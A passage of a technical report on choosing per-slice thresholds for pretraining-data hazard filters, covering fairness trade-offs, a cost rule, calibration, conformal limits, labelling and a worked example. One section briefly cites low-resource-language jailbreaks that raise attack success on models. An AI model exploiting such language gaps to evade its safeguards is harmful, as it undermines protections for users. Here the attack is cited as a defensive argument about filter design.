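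An equal false positive rate gives every slice the same retained fraction, as long as all harmless documents count as useful. To equalize the rate here, the filter has to remove gardening pages with a 3% chance of being hazardous and keep toxicology pages with an 18% chance. But equal retained fractions don't guarantee equal losses of ability, because the model can learn more of what some slices teach from the rest of the corpus.

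Setting thresholds for equal recall catches the same share of hazards in every slice. Here it also gives equal false positive rates, but only because the classifier is equally accurate in both slices. Classifiers are often less accurate in rare slices. If the bell curves for toxicology were only one standard deviation apart, keeping the false positive rate at 8.7% would cut recall there from 74% to 36%. Keeping recall at 74% would raise the false positive rate to 36%.

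Requiring the filter to keep a minimum amount of material from each slice protects slices that are already small, but makes the filter less safe in slices with a high base rate of hazardous documents. In an earlier example, a slice of 5,000 documents had only 500 harmless ones. A rule that kept at least 1,000 documents from that slice would have to keep at least 500 hazardous ones.

The sixth rule, least expected cost, sets thresholds according to how bad each kind of error is. It gives the global threshold when each kind is equally bad in every slice, and separate thresholds when this varies between slices. For developers who want a compromise between total benefit and fairness, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that the best available trade-offs come from applying a separate threshold for each group to calibrated probabilities.

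### Why calibrated scores and equal error rates conflict

In general, a filter can't have both scores that mean the same thing in every slice and error rates that are the same in every slice. Suppose a simple classifier gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.6, and both are calibrated in two slices of 1,000 documents each. The filter removes everything that scores 0.6.

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
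| Documents scored 0.1 (hazardous ones) | 900 (90) | 500 (50) |
| Documents scored 0.6 (hazardous ones) | 100 (60) | 500 (300) |
| Base rate | 15% | 35% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 40% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 4.7% | 31% |

A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of hazard in both slices, but harmless documents in slice B are more than six times as likely to be removed as those in the other slice. The developer could equalize these removal rates by lowering some scores in slice B, but those scores would then understate the risk.

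Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no scoring method can avoid a conflict of this kind. They asked for calibrated scores in each group, the same average score for harmless cases in both groups, and the same average score for hazardous cases. A short calculation shows the problem. Let a be the average score of harmless documents and b the average score of hazardous ones. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so:

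base rate = (1 − base rate) × a + base rate × b

Rearranging gives:

base rate / (1 − base rate) = a / (1 − b)

If a and b are the same in two slices, the base rates must also be the same, unless the classifier is perfect (a = 0 and b = 1). Relaxing the fairness conditions helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

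Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict between equal precision and equal error rates. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows why:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

At 50% precision and 80% recall, the false positive rate is 0.8% in a slice that is 1% hazardous and 8.9% in one that is 10% hazardous. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that slices with different base rates can have the same recall and precision, but only if their false positive rates differ.

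These results came from a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the program's precision was similar for both groups. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

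*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that developers should usually stop trying to equalize error rates across groups. An error rate averages over all the cases in a group, including those far from the threshold, so it depends heavily on how risk is distributed within the group. Forcing the rates to match can leave everyone worse off. In one example, the best threshold for both groups was a 25% risk of violent crime, but equal false positive rates required thresholds of 17% for one group and 31% for the other.

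This argument also applies to data filters, except that a high false positive rate may also come from annotators' mistakes. A high rate is still a good reason to read the removed documents, even if equal rates are a poor target.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous, V the value of keeping a harmless document, and C the cost of keeping a hazardous one. If removing a document has a value of zero, the expected value of keeping it is:

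(1 − p) × V − p × C

The filter should remove the document when this is negative, which happens when:

p > V / (V + C)

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* derives a more general version that also counts the benefits of correct removals. Only the ratio of V to C matters. With V = 1 and C = 9, the developer is willing to lose nine harmless documents to remove one hazardous one.

| Cost of keeping a hazardous document (C) | Threshold if V = 1 | Threshold if V = 5 |
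|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

With V = 1 and C = 9, the total loss from errors in the gardening and toxicology example is 3,515 under the global threshold, 4,228 under equal error rates and 4,809 under equal shares. If toxicology text is so scarce that each harmless page is worth five times as much, the threshold for that slice rises to 0.36. The filter then removes 320 harmless toxicology pages instead of 1,428, but it keeps 423 hazardous ones instead of 159.

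For the most serious hazards, scarcity makes little difference to how strict the filter has to be. With C = 1,000, the threshold rises only from 0.001 to 0.005, so the filter still has to remove a page with a 1% chance of being hazardous. It would still remove 71% of harmless toxicology pages, down from 91%.

A higher base rate alone doesn't justify a different threshold. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and on what each score means, not on how common each score is in a group. The toxicology slice needs a looser threshold only if its pages are worth more or its hazards do less harm.

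V is hard to estimate. For the trivia facts that Kandpal and colleagues studied, accuracy rose by a roughly fixed amount for each tenfold increase in documents. If accuracy on a whole slice follows the same pattern, each document in a slice one-fifth the size adds about five times as much accuracy. But by the same reasoning, each document in a slice a thousand times smaller would be worth a thousand times as much, which would raise the threshold to 0.99 with C = 9. A developer also has to consider how many people would benefit from the extra accuracy and what they would use it for.

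A document's value also depends on which others the filter keeps, so V rises as the filter removes more of a slice. The developer may have to set a threshold, count what is left and recalculate. C can change too. If the filter has removed every English copy of a dangerous method, the one remaining copy in Danish matters much more than it would among hundreds of others.

### When a score means different things in different slices

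The cost rule works only if scores are calibrated within the slice. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 dialect posts a score of 0.40, but only 10 are hazardous. With V = 5 and C = 9, the threshold is 0.36, so the filter removes all 1,000 posts. It loses harmless posts worth 4,950 to avoid a cost of 90. With a calibrated score of 0.01, the rule would have kept them all.

Scores can also be too low. If 1,000 posts in another slice score 0.05 but 30% of them are hazardous, a threshold of 0.10 keeps them all. With V = 1, the 700 harmless posts are worth 700 in total, but the 300 hazardous posts do 2,700 in harm.

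*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that using miscalibrated scores amounts to applying the wrong threshold to a group. For example, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A single cut-off of seven would therefore flag women at a lower risk of reoffending than men. Applying the same risk threshold to both groups would require separate cut-offs on the raw score.

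Language can shift scores in a similar way. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* used the internal activity of three models to score requests for harmfulness. Harmful requests scored lower in six low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Thresholds set on high-resource languages therefore often fitted the low-resource languages poorly, especially for two of the models. Adding one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the target language often improved the classification. These scores were for requests to a model, so they don't show how far a training-data filter's scores would shift.

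Scores that are well calibrated over the whole corpus may be poorly calibrated on a rare slice, so a developer needs to compare them with human labels inside the slice before using the cost rule there.

### How builders of multilingual corpora set thresholds

Most of the practical experience with separate thresholds comes from filters that identify a page's language or judge its quality. Penedo and colleagues used both kinds for FineWeb2. Their language identifier gives each document a confidence score, and they set the cut-off for each language with one formula:

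threshold = median score − standard deviation, but no lower than 0.3 and no higher than 0.9

A language with a median of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would get a threshold of 0.87. One with a median of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.30 would get the minimum of 0.3, because the median minus the standard deviation is only 0.25. The researchers based the formula on models trained with different thresholds in nine languages. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, while Swahili did best at around 0.3, even though that removed almost 65% of its documents. An older corpus, mC4, used 0.7 for every language.

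For quality, they compared five ways of adapting English rules, such as limits on repeated words:

- Use the English threshold unchanged.
- Place the threshold the same number of standard deviations from the average as in English.
- Remove the same share of documents as in English.
- Remove 10% of a reference collection, such as Wikipedia.
- Scale the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

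The comparison used 207 models with about 1.5 billion parameters each, and the best method depended on the group of rules. Removing 10% of the reference collection worked best for one group, matching the English share for another, and standard deviations for the third. The researchers left out combinations that removed more than 75% of the data, so the results provide little evidence about the severe losses that matter most to a rare slice. FineWeb2 as a whole produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, although corpora designed by hand for a single language sometimes did better still.

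*DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) replaced fixed thresholds with anomaly detection. The researchers described each document with eight numbers, including its length, its share of repeated words and its share of toxic or profane words. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then split the documents at random until each stood alone. Unusual documents need fewer splits, so they get higher anomaly scores. The process removed about 7.69% of documents.

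The researchers tested the method by further training a 1B-parameter model in nine languages. The method scored higher than fixed thresholds in eight of them and tied in Telugu. The gap was largest in Swahili, where the scores were 0.29 and 0.13. Some of the smaller gaps are less certain, since the paper gives two different scores for the same method in Thai, 0.18 and 0.21.

Anomaly detection still needs a threshold, and Shen and colleagues used the algorithm's default. It is also a poor guide to safety, because hazardous text would look normal in a slice that contains a lot of it, and harmless text in a rare dialect could look anomalous in a corpus of the standard language.

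Other builders have used classifiers to select the best documents. *MuRating* (2025) applied an equal-share rule, keeping the top 10% of tokens in every language. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, by Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, kept 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, so that each language had about 70 billion tokens. The gains over unfiltered data were smaller in Arabic and Danish, which were filtered less. The final released corpus nevertheless kept 10% in all 20 of its languages, including those two.

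That choice may not suit every language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) tested different shares with 1B-parameter models and a classifier trained on many languages.

| Language | Share kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 40.6% |
| French | 15% | 42.1% |
| Spanish | 10% | 38.6% |
| Spanish | 15% | 39.0% |
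| Arabic | 10% | 37.0% |
| Arabic | 20% | 37.1% |
| Arabic | 56% | 37.6% |

The Arabic models trained on less text went through it five or ten times, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of repetition. A developer with a rare slice would face the same problem. The differences are also small. Changing the random seed used to train the classifier moved accuracy by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic, enough to cast doubt on every difference except perhaps the French improvement.

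### A toxicity filter with separate cut-offs

The closest example of a safety threshold set separately for each language comes from *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model. Its developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each, so the cut-off score could differ between languages.

Setting thresholds by share rather than by score made sense because the classifiers had trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, so their scores would overstate the risk in ordinary web text. If 1% of a language's pages are toxic, a page that scores 0.9 on a classifier calibrated on an even mix has only about an 8% chance of being toxic. But using the same share for all nine languages is appropriate only if toxic text is about equally common in each.

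The developers did not apply toxicity or quality filters beyond the 20 languages with the most data, because the amount of text drops off quickly. To preserve the balance between languages, they used a random third of the text in the other languages in the first three stages of training and a random tenth in the last two. A random cut at least preserves the mix of subjects and styles, which a biased filter would not.

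These 5% cuts are much better evidence of what developers do than of what works. Developers can choose a quality threshold by training small models and comparing their accuracy. The same test can't set a safety threshold, because accuracy on school subjects or reading comprehension doesn't measure the harm a kept document might do. Mistakes can also be far more serious in a safety filter, since keeping instructions for a weapon could contribute to a disaster, while keeping a dull page only wastes a little computing power. The quality experiments support adapting thresholds to each language, but a safety filter shouldn't use their 10% or 56% as its target.

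### Objections to separate thresholds

A slice with a looser threshold could become the system's weak point, because people who want harmful help can choose which language to use. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the attack success rate on one model from under 1% to 79%. In newer tests, reported in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

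This is a strong argument against loosening a guardrail, since an attacker will look for the slice with the lowest recall. It is weaker for training data when the harm depends on the amount of bad text. In the worked example at the start of this report, the filter missed 5,000 of the corpus's 100,000 hazardous documents. Cutting recall from 95% to 50% in the rare slice would add about 22 missed documents, an increase of less than half a percent. That hardly matters for insults or profanity, but a single document might be enough to teach a model the design of a weapon, which it could then repeat in another language. Developers should therefore loosen thresholds only for milder hazards.

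Another objection is that someone has to choose the slices. Penedo and colleagues note that if a language identifier has no label for a language, text in that language will end up under another label or disappear. Text that mixes languages may not fit any slice. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists such text, along with dialect and writing about identity, as legitimate expression that current methods can suppress.

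A global threshold has the same problem, because it treats the whole corpus as one slice, so the largest groups determine the average. Developers can make their choice of slices easier to challenge by publishing the list and asking people who use a language or work in a field to propose others. They also need a default threshold for text that fits no slice and a rule for documents that belong to two. For serious hazards, it is safer to apply the stricter of the two thresholds.

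A developer who tunes hundreds of thresholds will fit some of them to noise. Suppose ten candidate thresholds are equally good for a slice, but test results vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of the ten will appear about 1.2 points better than average by chance. FineWeb2's formula for language-identification thresholds reduces this risk because it sets every threshold the same way and limits their range. Developers can also share a threshold among related slices until there is good evidence that one needs its own.

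### Matching the threshold to the hazard and the slice

The table below applies the cost rule with V = 1 for common slices and V = 5 for rare ones. The costs are illustrative, and developers should replace them with their own estimates. The cost rule can't supply a threshold for a slice until someone has checked the scores against labels from that slice, so the last column gives a temporary measure for unchecked slices.

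| Severity of hazard | Common slice | Rare slice, calibrated scores | Rare slice, unchecked scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, such as profanity (C = 9) | 0.10 | 0.36 | Keep the text and have people read a sample |
| Serious, such as instructions for fraud (C = 100) | 0.01 | 0.05 | Set flagged documents aside until people have labelled a sample |
| Gravest, such as weapons that could kill thousands (C = 1,000 or more) | 0.001 or lower | 0.005 or lower, with recall no worse than in common slices | Exclude flagged documents from training and store them securely for expert review |

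## Setting a threshold from few labelled examples

The cost rule requires checking scores against labels from the slice itself, but a rare slice provides few labels. If people read 100 random documents from the 5,000-document slice in the worked example, they would find one hazardous document on average. Several statistical methods can extract more information from a small sample, and it makes sense to start with the simplest.

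### Exact limits on an error rate

Suppose people have found 30 hazardous documents in a slice and the filter catches all of them. Its miss rate, the share of hazardous documents that it keeps, appears to be zero. But a filter with a miss rate of 9.5% would also catch all 30 about one time in 20, because 0.905 to the power of 30 is 0.05. The test therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than 9.5%. For n hazardous documents and no misses:

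upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A filter has to catch 59 hazardous documents without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

If the filter misses k documents, the upper limit is the rate U at which k or fewer misses would happen 5% of the time:

P(at most k misses among n documents, if the miss rate is U) = 0.05

One miss among 30 examples raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 14.9%. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses it to choose a threshold that decides which inputs a simpler model can handle. A filter's developer could start with the strictest threshold, loosen it in small steps, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the target miss rate. Choosing the threshold with the lowest error rate in the sample doesn't work as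 well, because the true rate is often higher.

The method's weakness is that it needs many hazardous documents, and the rare slice has only 50. Even if people found all 50 and the filter caught every one, the upper limit on the miss rate for similar future text would be 5.8%.

### Borrowing strength from other slices

Harmless documents are easier to find, but a developer may still have very few labels. If the filter flags nine of ten harmless documents in a slice, the raw false positive rate is 90%. Partial pooling moves such an estimate towards the average for all slices, and moves it further when the slice has fewer labels. A common version describes how rates vary between slices with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). If the filter flags x of n harmless documents:

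pooled rate = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

The sum a + b is the strength of the prior, and works like that many imaginary documents added to the sample. Suppose the average false positive rate is 2%. With Beta(2, 98), the pooled estimate for the slice is 11/110, or 10%. With the weaker Beta(0.2, 9.8), it is 9.2/20, or 46%. A strong prior can therefore hide the high false positive rates that the developer is looking for.

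The spread between slices shows how strong the prior should be. If m is the average rate and each slice has n labels:

true variance = observed variance − m(1 − m)/n

strength = m(1 − m) / true variance − 1

If the average rate is 2% and each slice has 100 labels, chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 2.0 points, the slices differ little and the strength is about 100. If it is 4.4 points, the strength is about 10.

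Pooling data across subgroups often improves estimates. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) reports that a pooling estimator measured models' performance on subgroups more precisely than estimates from each subgroup's data alone, and agreed with those data when the subgroup was large. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) combined a few labels with many unlabelled scores. Sharing information between groups made little difference in most cases, but it prevented occasional very large errors.

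However, a single beta distribution fits badly if most slices have a rate near 2% and a few have a rate near 90%. Under Beta(2, 98), nine false flags in ten documents would occur in about two slices per 100 billion, and even under the weaker prior, in about four per million. A developer should calculate this probability before pooling and leave out any slice whose result is this unlikely. Ten documents are enough to be 95% confident that this slice's false positive rate is above 60%, so its estimate doesn't need data from the other slices. *Model-based metrics* (2021), which also recommends partial pooling for small groups, warns that there is "no substitute for better data".

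### Conformal thresholds for each group

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking scores, so it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to apply it separately to each category of data. For a filter, the developer takes n harmless documents from the slice that the classifier did not train on. Each new document with score s then gets a p-value:

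p = (1 + number of the n documents that score s or higher) / (n + 1)

The filter removes the new document if p is no larger than the target false positive rate. This keeps the average false positive rate at or below the target if the new harmless documents come from the same mix as the n documents.

With n harmless documents, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With ten, it is 1/11, or 9.1%, so a filter with a 5% target would never remove anything. A 5% target needs at least 19 harmless documents, and a 1% target needs 99.

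The guarantee holds only on average over the samples that the developer might have drawn, so the threshold set from any one sample can miss the target. With 19 documents, the filter removes whatever scores higher than all of them, and there is a 38% chance that its true false positive rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, warn that the method can perform badly on small classes for this reason, even though it is correct on average. The same problem appeared in *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of software that confirms whether surgeons have a safe view before they cut. Separate conformal limits for each group fixed the systematic errors, but 19% to 32% of resampled calibrations still exceeded at least one limit.

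Vovk also gave an exact condition for a guarantee that holds for the sample actually drawn. If the threshold lets the filter remove r of the n harmless documents, the developer can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α when:

P(at most r removals among n documents, if the rate is α) ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 5%, this takes 59 harmless documents with no removals, or 93 with one. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses the same kind of calculation to set thresholds for many types of classifier. Its simulations show that choosing a threshold so that the error rate in the sample matches the target fails to control the true rate. In the surgical study, a stricter rule that gave this extra certainty confirmed 6 of 62 adequate views in time, compared with 11 under the ordinary group limits.

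*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal thresholds to classifiers that detect spam and phishing emails. It used 2,000 legitimate emails to set each of these thresholds, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The other thresholds in the table come from a separate validation set.

| Classifier | False positive rate, ordinary threshold | False positive rate, conformal threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
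|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o lost so much recall because it gave only ten different scores, which left few places to put a threshold. Averaging three varied answers for each email produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2%. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, far more than a rare slice usually has, and they give no guarantee about recall or about subgroups.

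A filter can meet its false positive target and still miss most hazardous documents. If the average classifier scores of a slice's hazardous and harmless documents are only one standard deviation apart, a 5% false positive rate gives a recall of about 26%. The developer can instead limit the miss rate by ranking hazardous documents to set a conformal threshold, but a 5% limit then requires 19 of them.

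*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the internal structure of an image classifier to predict separate thresholds for slices with no labels. The predicted adjustments raised coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points, but only after they were shrunk to about a tenth of their size. At full strength, they did great damage. Image classes also differ from slices of text, so the result supports making small adjustments but does not provide a ready method for filters.

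### Multicalibration

Conformal methods control an error rate, while the cost rule requires scores that work as probabilities. Multicalibration corrects the scores. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defined a predictor as multicalibrated if its scores are approximately calibrated in every group on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, so a document can count as both Slovak and medical.

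The algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores where the average score differs too much from the observed rate of hazardous documents. For example, only 5% of Slovak documents with scores around 0.4 might be hazardous. The algorithm lowers those scores and searches again, because correcting one group's scores can make another's less accurate. It stops when it finds no large errors.

The difficulty is again the number of labels. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, proved that measuring calibration to within ε takes a random sample of roughly this size:

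labels ≈ logarithmic factor / (ε² × γ × ψ)

Here γ is the group's share of the corpus, and ψ is the share of the group whose scores fall in the range. For the rare slice, γ is 0.0005. If ε and ψ are both 0.1, the formula gives 2,000,000 labels before the logarithmic factor. About 1,000 of those would come from the slice, and about 100 of that 1,000 would have scores in the range. A developer who samples the slice directly therefore needs only about 1,000 labels.

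*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the multicalibration error can take about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. With a fixed number of groups, it takes only four times as many. But this result weights each group's error by the group's size, so the rare slice can never contribute more than 0.0005 to the error, even if all its scores are wrong. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives a similar warning about small groups. Developers should therefore check the unweighted error within the slice.

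Multicalibration works at scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models. It finds groups automatically from features that developers choose. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling, a common way to calibrate scores, on 24 of 27 models. The algorithm stops when further corrections no longer reduce the average error on held-out data, but a slice with 0.05% of the data barely affects that average. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) also cites experiments in which setting data aside for multicalibration did worse than ordinary training and calibration. For a single rare slice, estimating the hazardous share in a few wide score ranges is usually simpler.

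### Choosing which documents to label

Random sampling wastes labels on documents that won't affect the decision. Dividing the slice into bands by score and labelling some documents from each works better. The bands near possible thresholds need the most labels, because those labels determine where the threshold goes. Removed documents also need many, to show what is lost by filtering. Some low-scoring documents should be labelled too, because hazards that the classifier fails to recognise would be among them.

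Such a sample contains too many high-scoring documents, so the developer has to weight each band by its true size:

estimated hazardous documents = sum over bands of (documents in band / labels in band) × hazardous labels in band

Weighting makes the estimate sensitive to chance. If 100 labelled documents represent 2,500, each hazardous one found adds 25 to the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer can change the total a lot. The remedy is to label more documents in large bands where a single discovery would change the threshold.

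A language model can label thousands of documents cheaply, but it may make more errors on one class than the other. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged too many harmless items. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest overall gap but the highest miss rate. People who know the slice therefore have to check a random sample of the model's labels and report the results for harmful and harmless documents separately.

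They can then correct the model's estimate:

corrected share = model's share for all documents + (people's share − model's share for the checked documents)

Suppose a model calls 8% of a large band hazardous. In a random sample of 100 documents from that band, the model calls 10 hazardous, and people call only three of those 10 hazardous and none of the other 90. Using the sample to correct the model's 8% gives 8% + 3% − 10%, or 1%. With seven disagreements in 100 documents, the standard error of this estimate is 2.6 percentage points. The people's labels alone give 3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The model's labels can make the estimate worse unless they agree with people's labels nearly all the time.

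### How translated and synthetic examples mislead

Developers who lack documents from a slice may translate some from English or ask a model to write them. This can produce estimates that are precise but wrong. Suppose the filter flags nine of ten harmless documents by native writers, but only four of 190 translated ones. Pooling the two sets gives 13 flagged out of 200, or 6.5%, with an upper limit of about 10%, but the false positive rate for real documents in the slice is still close to 90%. The translations may lack the local expressions that confuse the classifier.

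Synthetic hazardous documents can cause the opposite mistake by making the miss rate look too low. If a model writes 299 obvious threats and the filter catches them all, this shows a miss rate below 1% only for obvious threats written by that model. Real threats in the slice may contain slang or coded terms that the filter misses. The same doubt applies to the near-perfect scores of Kim and colleagues' retrained classifiers, because a model wrote the test prompts.

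A guarantee on the false positive rate can fail even when the data changes only from one source of real English text to another. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The rate on legitimate emails from another archive was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when the threshold was set on that archive. The change of source had little effect on Claude, so a developer can't know in advance how much a new source will matter.

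Translated and synthetic documents can help train a classifier, but the documents used to set its threshold should come from people who write in the slice. If there are only a few such documents, the developer should report them separately instead of adding them to the translations.

### A threshold for the 5,000-document slice

Suppose the hazard in the rare slice is serious but not catastrophic, such as instructions for fraud. With a value of 5 for a harmless document and a cost of 100 for a hazardous one, the cost rule removes documents that are more than 4.8% likely to be hazardous. The current filter removes the 4,503 of the 5,000 documents that have a raw score of 0.50 or more.

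The developer chooses four bands before seeing any labels, then has people familiar with the slice label 100 random documents from each band. The last column gives the exact 95% upper limit.

| Raw score | Documents | Hazardous among 100 labelled | Estimated hazardous documents | Upper limit on hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 497 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% |
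| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,600 | 1 | 16 | 4.7% |
| 0.95 or more | 403 | 9 | 36 | 15.2% |

Of the 400 labelled documents, 10 (2.5%) are hazardous. After weighting, the estimate is 52 in 5,000 (1.0%), close to the true figure of 50.

A cautious rule is to keep a band only if its upper limit is below 4.8%. The lower three bands pass and the highest one fails, so the new threshold is 0.95. The table compares the two thresholds using the sample estimates.

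| | Current threshold (0.50) | New threshold (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 4,503 | 403 |
| Harmless documents removed | 4,451 | 367 |
| Hazardous documents kept | 0 | 16 |
| Retained fraction (f) | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Total loss under the cost rule | 22,255 | 3,435 |

The current filter actually keeps two hazardous documents, which the sample missed. The new threshold lowers recall to about 69%, so the decision depends heavily on the assumed losses. It doesn't depend much on luck in the sample, because even if every band's hazardous share were at its upper limit, the new threshold would keep about 163 hazardous documents but still have a lower total loss, about 18,000 compared with 22,900.

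The four limits each have 95% confidence, but the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%. To be 95% confident in all four, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each. The limit for the third band then rises to 6.2%, and the band fails. If the developer labelled another 100 documents from that band and found one more hazardous document, the limit would fall to 4.0% and the band would pass.

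The same labels would lead to different decisions for other hazards. For mild profanity, with a cost of 9, the cut-off is 36%, and the developer could keep all four bands. For instructions that could kill thousands, the cut-off is 0.5% or lower. Showing that a band is below 0.5% takes 598 labels with no hazardous documents among them, so this sample can't justify loosening the threshold.

### When to merge the slice with a related one

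With only 20 labels per band, even a band with no hazardous documents among those labelled would have an upper limit of 13.9%, so the developer couldn't justify keeping any band. Merging the slice with a related one, such as a neighbouring dialect, would provide more labels but could introduce bias.

Suppose the highest band has 20 labels in the rare slice and 200 in the related one, and about 9% of its documents are hazardous. With its own labels alone, the rare slice's estimate has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Merging reduces this to 1.9 points. If d is the difference between the two slices' true shares, merging also shifts the estimate by 200/220 of d. It reduces the expected squared error when:

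(200/220 × d)² < 0.064² − 0.019²

This holds if d is less than about 7 percentage points. The developer can't measure d well with 20 labels, so people who know both slices should judge whether merging them makes sense before they see the results.

Unlabelled scores help with that judgement. Ding and colleagues merge classes whose scores have similar distributions, and prove how much this can weaken a conformal guarantee. They compare the share of each class that scores below a given value, and take the largest gap across all values. If that gap is 0.03 for the harmless documents in two slices, a 5% limit on the false positive rate becomes 8% at worst. Chance alone could produce a gap of 0.19 with 100 labelled documents from each slice, but would rarely produce one above 0.03 with 5,000 scores from each. Nearly all the documents in these slices are harmless, so their unlabelled scores are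 a good substitute for the scores of documents labelled harmless.

The same score could still mean different risks in the two slices. Suppose 40% of the documents in the related slice's highest score band are hazardous, but reviewers find only two hazardous documents among 20 in the rare slice. If the rare slice had the same share, a sample of 20 would contain two or fewer only 0.4% of the time, so the developer should keep the slices separate.

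For image classifiers with a 10% error target, Ding and colleagues suggest using one threshold for all classes when most have fewer than about 10 labelled examples, merging classes when most have around 20 to 75, and setting a separate threshold for each class once even the rarest has about 100. A filter with a stricter target will need more examples. The developer also has to set aside some labelled examples for testing, because Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even an ideal set of thresholds showed no measurable improvement for the worst class.

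## Keeping rare material by means other than the threshold

For some slices, no threshold removes the hazardous documents without also removing many harmless ones. If a classifier's average scores for hazardous and harmless documents are only one standard deviation apart, a threshold that catches 95% of the hazardous ones also removes 74% of the harmless ones. The developer then needs an alternative to keeping or deleting all the flagged documents.

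### Sending flagged documents to a second reviewer

A second review helps most when the first filter uses little compute and is imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to find text on biological threats, and it flagged about 8% of their main corpus. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, to classify roughly 75,000 of the flagged web documents, and it placed only about 11% of them in the target subject.

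Those judgements helped train the small classifier that served as the second reviewer. Building it and running it on every flagged document took 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the language model. Two-thirds of that went to the larger model's labelling and rewriting of training examples, which a developer does only once. Running the small classifier accounted for about 0.25 percentage points.

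The reviewing classifier's own threshold determines how much flagged text is kept. In the last stage of training, the classifier cleared about half of the flagged documents at a threshold of 0.0105, and it would have cleared more than three-quarters at 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For sparse slices, a developer could instead send the same flagged documents to a better reviewer.

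Reviewing the flagged documents again is practical because sparse slices are small. In the worked example, the filter flagged 4,503 of the rare slice's 5,000 documents. At two minutes each, a person would need 150 hours to review them. Suppose instead that a stronger model screens them first, clearing 90% of the harmless documents and catching 90% of the hazardous ones. The retained fraction rises from 0.10 to 0.91, and the slice keeps about seven hazardous documents. Checking the 490 or so documents the model did not clear would then take a person about 16 hours.

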